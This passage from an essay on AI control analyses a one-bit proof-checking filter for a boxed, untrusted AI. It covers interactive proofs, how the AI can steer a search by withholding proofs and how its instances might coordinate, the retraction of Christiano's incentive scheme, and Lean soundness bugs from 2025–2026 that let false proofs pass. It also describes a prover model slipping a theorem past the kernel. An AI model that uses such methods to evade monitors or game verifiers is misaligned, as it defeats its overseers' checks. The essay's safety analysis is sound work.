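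Over n rounds, the chance of error is at most n × d divided by the size of the number system. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) sets out to give a machine-checked proof of this bound. It stresses that the verifier must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, since a prover using high degrees could match the right values at many more points. For a formula with 100 variables and 100 conditions of three variables each, the degree is at most 300. The prime should exceed 2^100, so that a large number of solutions cannot leave a remainder of 0. The chance of error is then below 30,000/2^100, or about one in 4 × 10^25.

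These odds hold only if the prover cannot predict the random numbers. In the small example, a prover that knew the verifier would pick 40 could send p(x) = 79x + 11. Then p(0) + p(1) = 11 + 90 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 0, and p(40) = 3,171, which leaves a remainder of 40. The false claim would pass both checks. A filter that uses interactive proofs therefore has to include its source of random numbers in the trusted base.

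### The IP-oracle

In 2022, a post on LessWrong proposed putting such a conversation inside the box. The AI plays the prover, a trusted program plays the verifier, and only the verdict leaves the box. The post calls this design an IP-oracle and the ordinary one-bit filter an NP-oracle.

The IP-oracle closes the gap in the digit-by-digit search. When the operators ask whether a divisor of 1001 begins with 00, the AI has to prove that none does. If it proves neither answer, the filter reports a failure. An AI that refused to submit 7 could no longer lead the operators to 11, because it would first have to prove the false statement that no divisor begins with 0, so the operators get either 7 or no divisor at all. The filter can now report "yes", "no" or "failed", but for any given question the AI can cause only the true answer or a failure, apart from the tiny chance of error. The number of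 possible transcripts after k questions is therefore still at most 2^k.

As a shortcut, the post also suggests that the operators ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions. Only one string fits that description, so the filter could safely release the AI's whole answer once the AI had proved that its answer was that string. A program can find this string by trying every candidate in turn and reusing the same memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

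Complexity theorists had already worked out a general form of this idea without reference to AI. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) study protocols in which a prover helps a verifier find a particular solution, and a malicious prover has almost no chance of getting a different one accepted. They observe that the sum-check protocol can show that a solution comes first in alphabetical order, in a number of rounds that grows with the problem's size. They also give evidence that the hardest problems in NP have no such protocol with a fixed number of rounds. The number of rounds matters little for a filter, because the conversation happens inside the box and people outside see only its result.

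The prover's workload matters much more, and the 2022 post left it as an open question. In the original protocols, the prover goes through the formula's complete truth table, which has 2^100 rows for 100 variables. This is impractical even for a superintelligent AI. A group at the Technical University of Munich has since been looking for provers that do little more work than a good solving program.

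*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a prover built on binary decision diagrams, which store a truth table in compressed form. Proving an answer took only a constant factor longer than finding it by the same method. The verifier's running time was negligible, and its chance of error was at most one in ten billion. The 2024 protocol by Czerner, Esparza and colleagues did something similar for a solving method from the 1960s. Modern methods are several orders of magnitude faster, and the protocol's designers say it has no practical implications yet.

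Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, cover a much broader class of refutations. They tested their protocol on formulas with up to 250 variables, and the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. However, the protocol needs two provers that cannot exchange information, and the verifier cannot confirm this. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues therefore consider such protocols unsuitable where security is at stake.

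A filter's operators could put the two provers in separate sealed boxes. The AIs might still predict each other's behaviour, but the mathematics covers provers that agree on a strategy beforehand. The boxes must keep each prover from learning which questions the verifier asks the other. The drawback is that a leak between the boxes could produce a false answer, which a leak from the original filter cannot do.

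### The shortest proof and the shortest one found

In Christiano's post, the operators originally asked "Is there a proof of length 2?" After a reader objected, he changed the question to "Can you find a proof of length 2?" The two questions may have different answers, and an IP-oracle can certify only an answer to the first.

The same reader had suggested an early version of the shortcut. The AI would submit a solution with a proof that no shorter one exists, and the filter would check both and release only the solution. Christiano replied that he was assuming a smart but not omniscient AI. He thought a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could show that their proof was the shortest.

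A program could in principle test every string shorter than a known proof, but a commenter who described this method called it completely impractical beyond about 2^70 strings. An interactive proof spares the verifier this work but not the prover, which still has to establish that every shorter string fails. There may be a clever argument for that, but we can't assume there is one. An AI might find a million-bit proof of an important theorem but be unable to show that no proof has 999,999 bits.

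*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) avoids this obstacle by covering only problems that computers can already solve in polynomial time. For these, an efficient prover can show that it has supplied the one agreed solution, and the verifier does much less work than solving the problem would take. But people are more likely to want a boxed AI for problems that have no known fast method.

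For most hard problems, then, the operators have to settle for the shortest proof the AI can find. That proof depends on the AI's ability as well as on the theorem. A weak prover that overlooked 7 would lead the divisor search to 11 without ill intent, and its reports would be identical to those of a strong prover that had found 7 and withheld it. Christiano admits that formalising what he means by the AI having no influence over such a result is "extremely subtle".

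### When a typical solution is harmful

A solution can be unsafe to use even if the prover is perfectly honest. In Christiano's example, if almost all the cancer cures that meet the operators' requirements would also wipe out humanity, a cure that nobody selected probably would too. These methods remove only the extra danger from an AI that searches the valid solutions for the worst one.

How much random constraints help depends on how common harmful solutions are. Suppose one valid design in a million is dangerous. An AI that can choose freely will submit a dangerous one, whereas random constraints will produce one about once in a million times. If 99% of valid designs are dangerous, random constraints offer little protection.

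The digit-by-digit search carries a different risk because it always returns the first of the shortest solutions, not a typical one. If leaving out a safety mechanism makes a design shorter, the search will favour designs without one, even if most valid designs include it. The 2022 post makes a related point about asking an IP-oracle for a program that scores best on some test. The AI would not have picked the program out of malice, but a program selected only for its score may still behave badly in situations the test did not cover.

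Formal proofs of mathematical theorems are the easiest case. A long derivation poses little danger to a reader if nobody wrote it with that reader in mind, and the chance that its unneeded steps happen to spell out a persuasive threat is negligible. Designs and programs are riskier because people want to build and run them.

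## What the AI can do by staying silent

An AI can withhold a proof by deliberately failing to submit one it could have given. The filter then outputs "no", just as it would if the AI had tried and failed. Even a perfect checker can't prevent this, because it can only reject bad submissions, not make the AI submit a good one.

### Steering a search with false failures

The search for a divisor of 1001 between 2 and 15 shows how an AI can steer the result by staying silent. The operators ask for the answer one binary digit at a time, always trying 0 before 1, and an honest prover leads them to 7 (0111). To give them 13 (1101) instead, the AI has to withhold an answer twice. It withholds 7 when they ask for a divisor beginning with 0, and then 11 (1011) when they ask for one beginning with 10.

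| Question | Honest search | Report | Steered search | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | no (7 withheld) |
| 2 | 00 | no | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 01 | yes | 10 | no (11 withheld) |
| 4 | 010 | no | 11 | yes |
| 5 | 011 | yes | 110 | yes |
| 6 | 0110 | no | 1100 | no |
| 7 | 0111 | yes | 1101 | yes |

Every "yes" in the steered search is true, and 13 does divide 1001. The reports don't look suspicious either, because an honest search for a divisor of 221 (13 × 17) would produce the same seven reports, since 13 is the only divisor of 221 in that range. Withholding only 7 leads to 11, so the AI can choose among three answers (7, 11 and 13), which amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

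The wrong divisor of 1001 would harm nobody, but a long proof gives the AI many more choices. If the proof has 100 places where either of two arguments would work, it has 2^100 versions, and an AI that stays silent at the right moments can lead the operators to any of them. The digit-by-digit search was supposed to prevent this. In a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt suggested that separate AIs might all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message to humanity.

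### When every "no" needs a proof

The AI cannot steer the search this way if it must also prove each "no", for instance through an interactive proof, because it cannot prove that 1001 has no divisor beginning with 0. If it proves neither answer, the search stops.

The AI can still choose when to stop. It can fail at any of the seven questions or answer them all, so the search has eight possible endings, which can carry three bits. That is more than the 1.6 bits it had for choosing a divisor, but less useful to it, because every digit the operators learn is a correct digit of 7. The operators can narrow the choice further by keeping all the reports inside the machine until the search is complete, so that they receive either 7 or nothing.

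A proof-checking filter protects a single search, but not a research programme. Suppose mathematicians ask about three conjectures in turn and plan to spend the next year building on the first one that gets a "yes". An AI that could prove all three can steer them to the third by staying silent about the first two. Requiring a proof of every "no" doesn't help, because the AI can give no answer and the mathematicians will still move on to the next conjecture.

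### Christiano's incentive argument

Christiano tried to remove the incentive to withhold answers. In his story, the owner of a genie's bottle sends a successful genie to another world, from which it cannot affect ours, and throws an unsuccessful one into a volcano. The argument that such incentives would make AIs answer honestly has five premises.

1. The filter reports "yes" only if it receives a valid proof, so an instance can be dishonest only by withholding one.
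2. The operators put each question to a new instance, reward it after a "yes" and destroy it after a "no", without exception.
3. Each instance cares more about its own reward than about anything that could happen afterwards, including the release of other AIs.
4. Nothing that happens later can undo the punishment or make up for it.
5. An instance with these preferences submits a proof whenever it has one.

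If all five conditions hold, the search returns the shortest proof that the instances can find, with ties broken alphabetically, and no instance has influenced the choice.

The first premise follows from the checker's soundness. The second is a promise the operators can easily keep, because there are only two outcomes and they can make sure beforehand that they are happy to follow through on either.

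The third and fourth depend on how people build the AI. Christiano's example is an AI whose goal is for somebody to press a reward button before anybody presses a punishment button. Once somebody presses either button, the AI has nothing left to gain or lose. He thought this would be far easier to build than an AI with human values, since people can at least write the goal down. Yudkowsky replied that what people could do once they knew how to write down stable goals was "a whole different topic from this sort of AI-boxing". This is a serious complaint, because the filter was meant for AIs whose goals nobody can vouch for, and this design requires the operators to vouch for the AI's goal.

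Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked why the operators couldn't request the shortest proof the AI can find, if the incentives make it honest anyway. Christiano answered that a reward works only if the operators can tell whether the AI has earned it. The filter can check whether an instance has supplied a proof that begins with 0110, but not whether a proof is the shortest one the AI knows.

### Coordination between instances

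In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Nesov's main objection was that if any of the instances stood to gain from control of the outside world, they would coordinate to get it, even though they couldn't talk to one another. Yudkowsky made a similar objection there, arguing that each instance can predict that the others are in a similar situation and reason as it does. They can then settle on the same plan by looking for one that stands out, even if their goals differ.

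The idea comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with 1 each. But if the players are copies of one program, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and defecting seems foolish. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* sets out a general decision method that leads to cooperation in this case. *Acausal Trade*, an online reference entry, extends the idea to agents that have no direct evidence of each other's existence and still benefit by each predicting what the other wants and doing it.

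Starting the same program afresh for every question creates nearly ideal conditions for this. The questions also carry some information from one instance to the next. An instance asked for a divisor whose binary digits begin with 10 can infer that an earlier instance failed to find one beginning with 0. If it also knows that 7 (0111 in binary) is a divisor, it can infer that the earlier instance may have stayed silent on purpose. Operators could close this channel by asking about every possible opening at once, but a four-digit binary answer has 30 openings and a hundred-digit one has more than 10^30.

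The commenter jimrandomh defended Christiano by comparing the genies' payoffs with those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For the genies, cooperating means withholding a proof and defecting means handing it over. If both hand over their proofs, both get their reward, and if both withhold, both die. Since each cares most about its own survival, each prefers mutual defection, and how well they predict each other makes no difference. Christiano said he would even let the genies talk freely, because a genie that dies for the others can receive nothing from them in return.

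He also doubted that a sacrifice between AIs with different goals made sense. If one wants paperclips and another wants to save human lives, there is no obvious scale for comparing the loss of ten paperclips with the saving of ten lives. Another commenter replied that instances wanting paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons could all hold out for a proof containing a message that persuades people to build a new AI, which would then make some of each. Christiano agreed that this would defeat his scheme if the instances valued such a future more than their immediate reward, which his third premise rules out.

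The defence holds in some cases, but jimrandomh's comparison assumes that both genies have a proof to hand over, and many instances in a digit-by-digit search have none. In an honest search for a divisor of 1001, the operators destroy the instances that receive questions 2, 4 and 6, because those questions have no valid answer. The operators destroy three instances and reward four in both of the searches in the table, but steering the search to 13 saves the second and fourth instances and causes the first and third to be destroyed instead.

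In some searches, withholding a solution even reduces the total number of instances destroyed. Suppose a problem's only solutions are 0111 and 1000. An honest search finds 0111 and destroys three instances. If the first instance withholds 0111, the next four questions are all answered "yes", the search ends at 1000, and the operators have destroyed only one instance. An instance that cared only about its own survival might well prefer that the first one withhold, if it had to choose a policy before knowing which question it would get.

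Wei Dai raised this kind of possibility about two years after the post appeared. He suggested that each genie might commit itself to cooperating before it had found a proof, while it didn't yet know whether it would be a "winner" or a "loser". *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* restates a puzzle he had already published about such commitments as a bet on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. The agent will be able to calculate the digit later, but has to choose its method of decision now. If it currently thinks both results equally likely, it will probably want a method that pays up even after seeing a proof that it has lost. That post calls itself very speculative and probably confused, so it only weakly supports claims about what a real AI would do. But whether a proof beginning with 0110 exists is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi, and an AI could adopt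 a policy before finding out.

### The retraction

Christiano first added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that identified the weak step. His argument that a genie would always take its reward had the same form as the familiar argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whose conclusion he rejected. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. An instance that reasons "the others' choices are out of my hands, so I may as well save myself" is reasoning the same way as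 someone who takes both boxes.

According to the note, the argument could also fail if an AI feared that it was only a simulation, and that someone would press the real reward button only if the simulated AI refused its reward. Nobody knew how to prove that an AI wouldn't act on such a fear. Christiano still thought at this stage that most of the objections rested on misunderstandings. But in a second note he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and he told Wei Dai the same in the comments.

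The fifth premise, that an instance with the right preferences always submits its proof, fails. Christiano had assumed that an AI decides what to do one question at a time, after learning which question it has, but nobody has shown that a capable AI would decide that way. The third and fourth premises are doubtful too. Even jimrandomh thought real AIs were unlikely to meet them, since an AI that took over the world might find an unforeseen way to reverse its punishment. These objections don't prove that AIs would withhold proofs, and rewards might well make withholding rarer. But the operators consider the AI dangerous and wanted a guarantee, and an incentive that probably works is a poor substitute.

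The rest of the filter does not depend on the incentives. A "yes" still means that the theorem follows from the axioms, and k questions still have at most 2^k sequences of answers. A search that demands a proof of every "no" also still works, because it never relied on the AI wanting to succeed. The digit-by-digit search without such proofs and the faster method of adding random constraints no longer work.

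Christiano had himself considered a repair in which the operators would destroy every trace of what a particular AI wanted, so that no AI that escaped later could repay it for its sacrifice. The only methods he could think of needed a quantum computer and relied on the second law of thermodynamics, and he called them completely impractical unless advanced AI was a very long way off.

jsteinhardt suggested giving the instances conflicting goals. This works best with two, where one can want exactly what the other wants to prevent. A third instance cannot be completely opposed to both, so it will usually have something to gain by siding with one of them.

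### Fixing the questions in advance

If the operators commit to a list of questions before the first run, or to a rule for choosing them, a surprising "no" can't prompt them to invent a question that the AI was steering them toward. They can also examine the possible sequences of answers before any AI can influence them.

However, a commitment does not stop the AI from choosing among the possible outcomes. The digit-by-digit search already follows a fixed rule, and the AI still steered it to 13. Writing down the order of their three conjectures beforehand would not help the mathematicians if they still planned to work on whichever conjecture got the first "yes". To prevent this, they would have to choose one conjecture by drawing lots and ask only about that one. The AI could then help with it or not, but it couldn't replace it with another.

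The drawback is that the operators can't learn as they go. Mathematicians usually respond to a failed proof by weakening the theorem or trying an intermediate step, but here the operators must plan those responses from the start. If they notice after the third question that they have misstated the fourth, they must either ask it anyway or abandon the sequence. Abandoning it is risky because an AI that can predict when they will give up can use that to influence them. In his defence of Christiano's scheme, jimrandomh added the condition that people must run the procedure to the end, whatever they expect the AIs to do, though he wasn't sure this was necessary.

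### Comparing different AIs

A false "no" goes uncorrected only if every AI that could have supplied the proof withholds it. The operators can therefore give the same theorem to several AIs of different designs, each in its own box, and accept a proof from any of them without needing to know which ones are honest.

If each of three AIs independently withheld a proof one time in ten, all three would do so only once in a thousand, but Nesov and Yudkowsky dispute that the AIs would act independently. AIs with different designs should find it harder to predict each other than copies of one program would, although nobody knows how much harder. And if only the strongest AI can find a proof, the silence of the weaker ones is no evidence of whether it is withholding one.

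Operators can also mix in theorems that people have already proved, to see whether an AI fails on something it should be able to prove. This would expose a lazy or clumsy AI. But an AI that recognised the test questions could answer those and withhold the proofs that mattered. This would be hard to detect, because nobody knows how difficult a new theorem should be to prove.

All this multiplies the computing required and the number of dangerous AIs that people have to contain. The operators also have to decide how to release the results. A machine that combines three results and releases only whether at least one succeeded still lets out one bit per question. Releasing the three results separately would help the operators identify an AI that keeps failing where others succeed, but it lets out up to three bits per question.

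### Questions with a single answer

Another of jsteinhardt's suggestions was to ask only questions with a unique answer. "Find a divisor of 1001" has several answers, but "list the prime factors of 1001 in ascending order" has only one, namely 7, 11, 13. A program can check that these numbers are prime and that their product is 1001. The AI can give the right list or nothing, so the filter could safely release the list itself, provided it accepts only one way of writing the list.

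Operators can improve a yes-or-no question in a similar way. They ask for a proof of either the conjecture or its opposite, rather than only the conjecture, and the filter reports which one it received. If the axioms are consistent, at most one of the two has a proof. The AI can therefore cause only the true answer or a failure, and people who receive a negative answer know that the AI has disproved the conjecture. Some statements have no proof either way, and for those the filter will always report a failure.

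The drawback is that most problems people want a powerful AI to solve, such as writing a program or designing a drug, have many valid answers. Operators can force a single answer by asking for the shortest or the alphabetically first, but for hard problems the AI may be unable to prove that its answer meets that condition.

### Treating silence as no information

The easiest remedy is for people to respond to a "no" by doing exactly what they would have done if they had never asked. A team that had planned to test a new component for another year still does so, and does not take the "no" as a sign that the component is faulty.

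How much the operators can learn from a "no" depends on how often the AI withholds proofs it has. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the AI has a proof. If it never withholds one, a "no" reduces that chance to zero. If it withholds half the time, a "no" reduces the chance only to one third, and if it always withholds, the chance remains one half. If p is the chance that the AI has a proof and w is the chance that it withholds one, then after a "no" the chance that it has one is pw/(pw + 1 − p). The cautious assumption is that w is 1, because the operators don't know w and a hostile AI could make it high for exactly those theorems where a mistaken conclusion would do the most damage.

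Under this rule, the operators can't act on a "no". They can't use one to drop an unpromising conjecture, and they can't run a digit-by-digit search, in which each "no" determines the next digit. The only choice left to the AI is whether people follow the plan they made for a "yes" or the one they already had. If both plans are acceptable, the worst it can do by staying silent is refuse to help.

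## How far the checker can be trusted

An AI can cause a false "no" by staying silent, but people can plan for that. A false "yes" would be worse, because people would act on a theorem that might be untrue. The filter rules out a false "yes" only if its checker is sound.

### Gödel's theorems

One objection is that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no reliable checker can exist. His first incompleteness theorem covers any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a program can apply. If such a system is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove some statements. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists.

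These results limit what a prover can find, but a checker only has to decide whether a given text is a proof. If a statement is true but has no proof from the chosen axioms, the checker will reject every text the prover submits, and the filter will report "no". So Gödel's theorem means that some true statements can never get a "yes", but it doesn't make any "yes" false.

Gödel's argument depends on proof checking being mechanical. He gave every statement and every derivation a number, and showed that "m is the number of a proof of statement n" can be checked by calculation, just as "m is divisible by n" can. He needed this to write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof".

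Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. That is a reason for caution about the axioms, which the filter's safety argument treats as a separate premise. A checker can be sound even if the axioms contradict one another. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program is a sound checker, but the operators need only one sound checker, and they can pick a program written to be easy to inspect.

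The real danger is ordinary programming mistakes.

### Failures outside the kernel

Some of the best-documented recent mistakes are in Lean, a proof assistant that several AI developers use to train their models. A few were in its kernel, the small part that accepts or rejects proofs. Others were in the tools around the kernel, in the way Lean displays a statement, or in the runtime, which is the compiled code, memory management and arithmetic software that the kernel needs to run.

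*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the simplest example of a misleading display. A two-line file redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because the theorem is actually 1 × 0 = 0, but Lean displays it as "1 + 0 = 0" and lists no suspicious axioms. The file also passes lean4checker, a program that runs finished proofs through the kernel again. A filter that compared only the theorem's displayed text with the operators' text would let this file through, so the filter must also compare the definition of every symbol.

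In spring 2025, users found a failure in the tools around the kernel. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, had apparently proved that if some non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least as large as their count. The inequality is true, but the model had not proved it. At a crucial step, it had used a command that only searches Lean's library and suggests what to try next. Lean should have reported an error, but a bug made it drop the theorem without a message, so the kernel never received a proof to check.

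Rute points out that lean4checker would not have helped DeepSeek, though many people said DeepSeek should have used it. The tool rechecks whatever is in the finished file and does not detect that a theorem is missing. DeepSeek's model had used everyday commands to get a theorem past the kernel. Until then, people had believed that this required metaprogramming, meaning code that manipulates Lean itself.

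The runtime failed in a different way in 2026. Lean lets a proof run a long calculation in compiled code and accept the result, which is much faster than having the kernel do it. While trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of one text-handling function could give a different answer from the function's logical definition. Lean could then prove that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking as correct a false proof of the theorem that is tiny compared with the 13 million lines of Anthropic's genuine formal proof.

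A Lean developer proposed a fix for part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it within about three hours. Fixing the rest took five days. The kernel was not at fault, and the false proof could be detected because Lean's list of axioms included an extra one for the compiled calculation. A filter that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would have returned "no".

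Memory errors leave no such trace. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes to a release of 21 August, reports that Lean used a 32-bit counter to record how many places in a program were using a piece of data. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, a program could push the counter past its limit of about 2.1 billion. The kernel might then discard data it still needed, and an attacker could have extended this into a proof of False, Lean's standard name for a statement with no valid proof. The same release replaced an old version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because its bugs could occasionally make Lean give wrong results.

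Memory errors are the most serious runtime failures for a filter because attackers often use them to take over computers. An AI that took over the checker's computer could cause a false "yes" and could also try to send messages, which is another reason to have a separate device control the output.

### Kernel bugs in the summer of 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed an attacker to prove anything, but only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new ability.

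Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's file, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust.

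Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original creator, explained what had happened in a post-mortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The false proof exploited both bugs.

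On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had contained a fix for about a week. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

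Either explanation is a problem for a filter. If the AI had read the bug report, operators who are a week late with an update may be running a checker that the AI can defeat. If it had found the nanoda bug itself, updates would not protect against the next bug it finds.

The developers then searched the kernel for similar mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes to improve soundness, including the July fixes. Five of the twelve repair definite soundness bugs. Only two of these bugs could get a false proof past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might be cheating, and only if the user didn't also run an outside checker such as nanoda.

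The release of 21 August fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one using the company's internal models and reported it. The kernel stored and combined the results of comparisons in a way that could make a later result depend on the order of the earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent wrote two different false proofs that exploited this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

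The other bug was more worrying, because nanoda accepted the false proof too. When the kernel checked whether an expression was a proposition, it sometimes returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression as malformed. The developers had to fix this twice because another file contained a copy of the faulty code. The post-mortem had concluded in July that checking with an independent kernel still worked, since the Collatz proof had needed two distinct bugs, but less than a month later this false proof needed only one.

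*Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 14 September 2026) reports that the developers fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. These may include some of the August bugs.

People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case. Lean's kernel does a lot, though. It processes complicated definitions, remembers earlier results and calculates directly with large numbers, and most of the summer's kernel bugs were in features like these. A filter for simple arithmetic could use something closer to Peano Lab's 234-line checker. For advanced mathematics, a smaller kernel would mean longer proofs and slower checking, which may be worth accepting when the prover is dangerous.

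The developers' quick fixes for these bugs offer little reassurance. One hour is only the time from report to fix, and the bugs had been in the kernel for longer than that. The people who found them wanted them fixed, but a hostile AI that found one would have every reason to keep it secret until it could use it.

A one-bit filter makes this worse in one respect, because its operators destroy the proof. Mathematicians who learn of a kernel bug can recheck their old proofs with the corrected version, but the filter's operators have only a "yes" from a checker they now know to be faulty. They would have to ask the question again, and the AI might not be able or willing to answer it a second time.

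### Comparator and SafeVerify

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to deceive. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For everyday work, the two blue ticks Lean shows beside a theorem are enough. The developers recommend much stronger checks for proof competitions with large prizes and for "unaligned AI".

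| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement | Gaps in other theorems that the proof relies on |
| List of axioms | Shows unfinished steps and extra axioms | Code that adds theorems without checking them |
| lean4checker | Runs the finished proofs through the kernel again | Redefined symbols, missing theorems and deliberately malformed files |
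| Comparator with nanoda | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy and uses two kernels | Bugs that defeat both kernels, an escape from the sandbox or a badly worded theorem |

Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes the strongest of these tools in *Comparator*. People who want a proof write a challenge file containing the theorem with its proof left blank. Comparator then takes these steps:

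1. It builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that prevents a program from altering the rest of the computer.
2. It converts both into a plain export format.
3. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for this, through nanoda.

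Step 3 catches Rute's example because the "+" in the submitted theorem has a different definition from the "+" in the challenge. It also catches a missing theorem, as in DeepSeek's case.

A filter could do without the sandbox. Comparator needs one because a Lean file is also a program, which can do anything to the computer that builds it. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss warns that running somebody's Lean file could give you a virus. Operators of a boxed AI can make the AI build the file itself and submit the proof in the export format, which is only data. The AI could not then have used Hulin's bug, because it could not have run any code alongside the kernel. The operators would also not need to trust the sandbox, which has had problems. Comparator's users currently have to start it with a special setting that guards against a known vulnerability.

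Comparator can also let the solver fill in part of the statement, which is easy to abuse. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope of getting either "true" or "false". The solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Lean FRO therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this type. A one-bit filter should not leave such gaps, because the operators have to write the whole theorem and nobody outside reads what the AI submits.

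An older tool, *SafeVerify*, does a similar job. Its author, who writes as GasStationManager, created it to test programs that come with proofs of correctness. It compares a submission with a target file, rechecks the submission with the kernel and rejects any axioms beyond the standard three. It has been used to verify some entries on the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems for testing AI provers.

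SafeVerify provides no sandbox and trusts any other files the submission imports (Böving, Rute and Wieser, 2025). In January 2026, Hanson and GasStationManager (2026) discussed an invalid proof that had passed SafeVerify, and GasStationManager agreed that comparator's approach was safer. A month later, Hanson (2026) called comparator "a lot more airtight than lean4checker". When comparator was introduced in November 2025, though, Henrik Böving had cautioned that the public had not yet tested it under pressure. The Collatz bug was such a test, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could exploit the bug even through comparator.

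### Why failure rates do not multiply

Since one kernel can fail, the filter can require two or three to agree. If each of two kernels accepts one false proof in a million and their errors are independent, both will accept only one false proof in a trillion. This is a good estimate of the danger from accidental mistakes, which occur more or less at random.

An adversary chooses its proof deliberately. If the AI can write 10^15 different false proofs, about 1,000 of them will get past both kernels, and it needs only one. Even with 10^12 to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. A text of just 100 bits has about 10^30 possible versions, far more than either number. The AI would not have to try them all, because Lean's kernel and nanoda are both public, and a capable AI could study the code and work out where each goes wrong.

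It makes more sense to ask how likely each kernel is to contain a bug that the AI can find. Nobody knows, but invented figures can illustrate how the risks combine. Suppose each kernel has a 20% chance of having such a bug of its own, and there is a 5% chance that all the kernels share one because their developers made the same mistake. Suppose also that the AI can always combine separate bugs in one submission, as in the Collatz proof.

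| Kernels that must agree | Calculation | Chance that the AI can cause a false "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) | 24% |
| 2 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2²) | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2³) | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2¹⁰) | 5.0% |

On these figures, adding a second kernel helps a great deal but adding a tenth hardly helps at all, because extra kernels don't protect against a flaw they all share. An AI that has found a way past the kernels can also use it on every later question until somebody changes the software.

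The Collatz case also shows that the exact wording of a guarantee matters. *Validating a Lean Proof* lists protection against bugs that are present in some kernels but not all. The Collatz proof passed both kernels, even though neither of the bugs involved was present in both. *Comparator* gives the stricter, correct condition that at least one of the two kernels must have no soundness bug. A user with the old version of nanoda did not meet this condition in late July 2026.

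When one kernel's code is copied from another's, the two are likely to share flaws. Lean4lean, a third kernel for Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because this part of its code was translated from the official kernel. But the developers believe Lean4lean did not have the August bug that defeated both the official kernel and nanoda. Neither bug alone would have defeated all three kernels.

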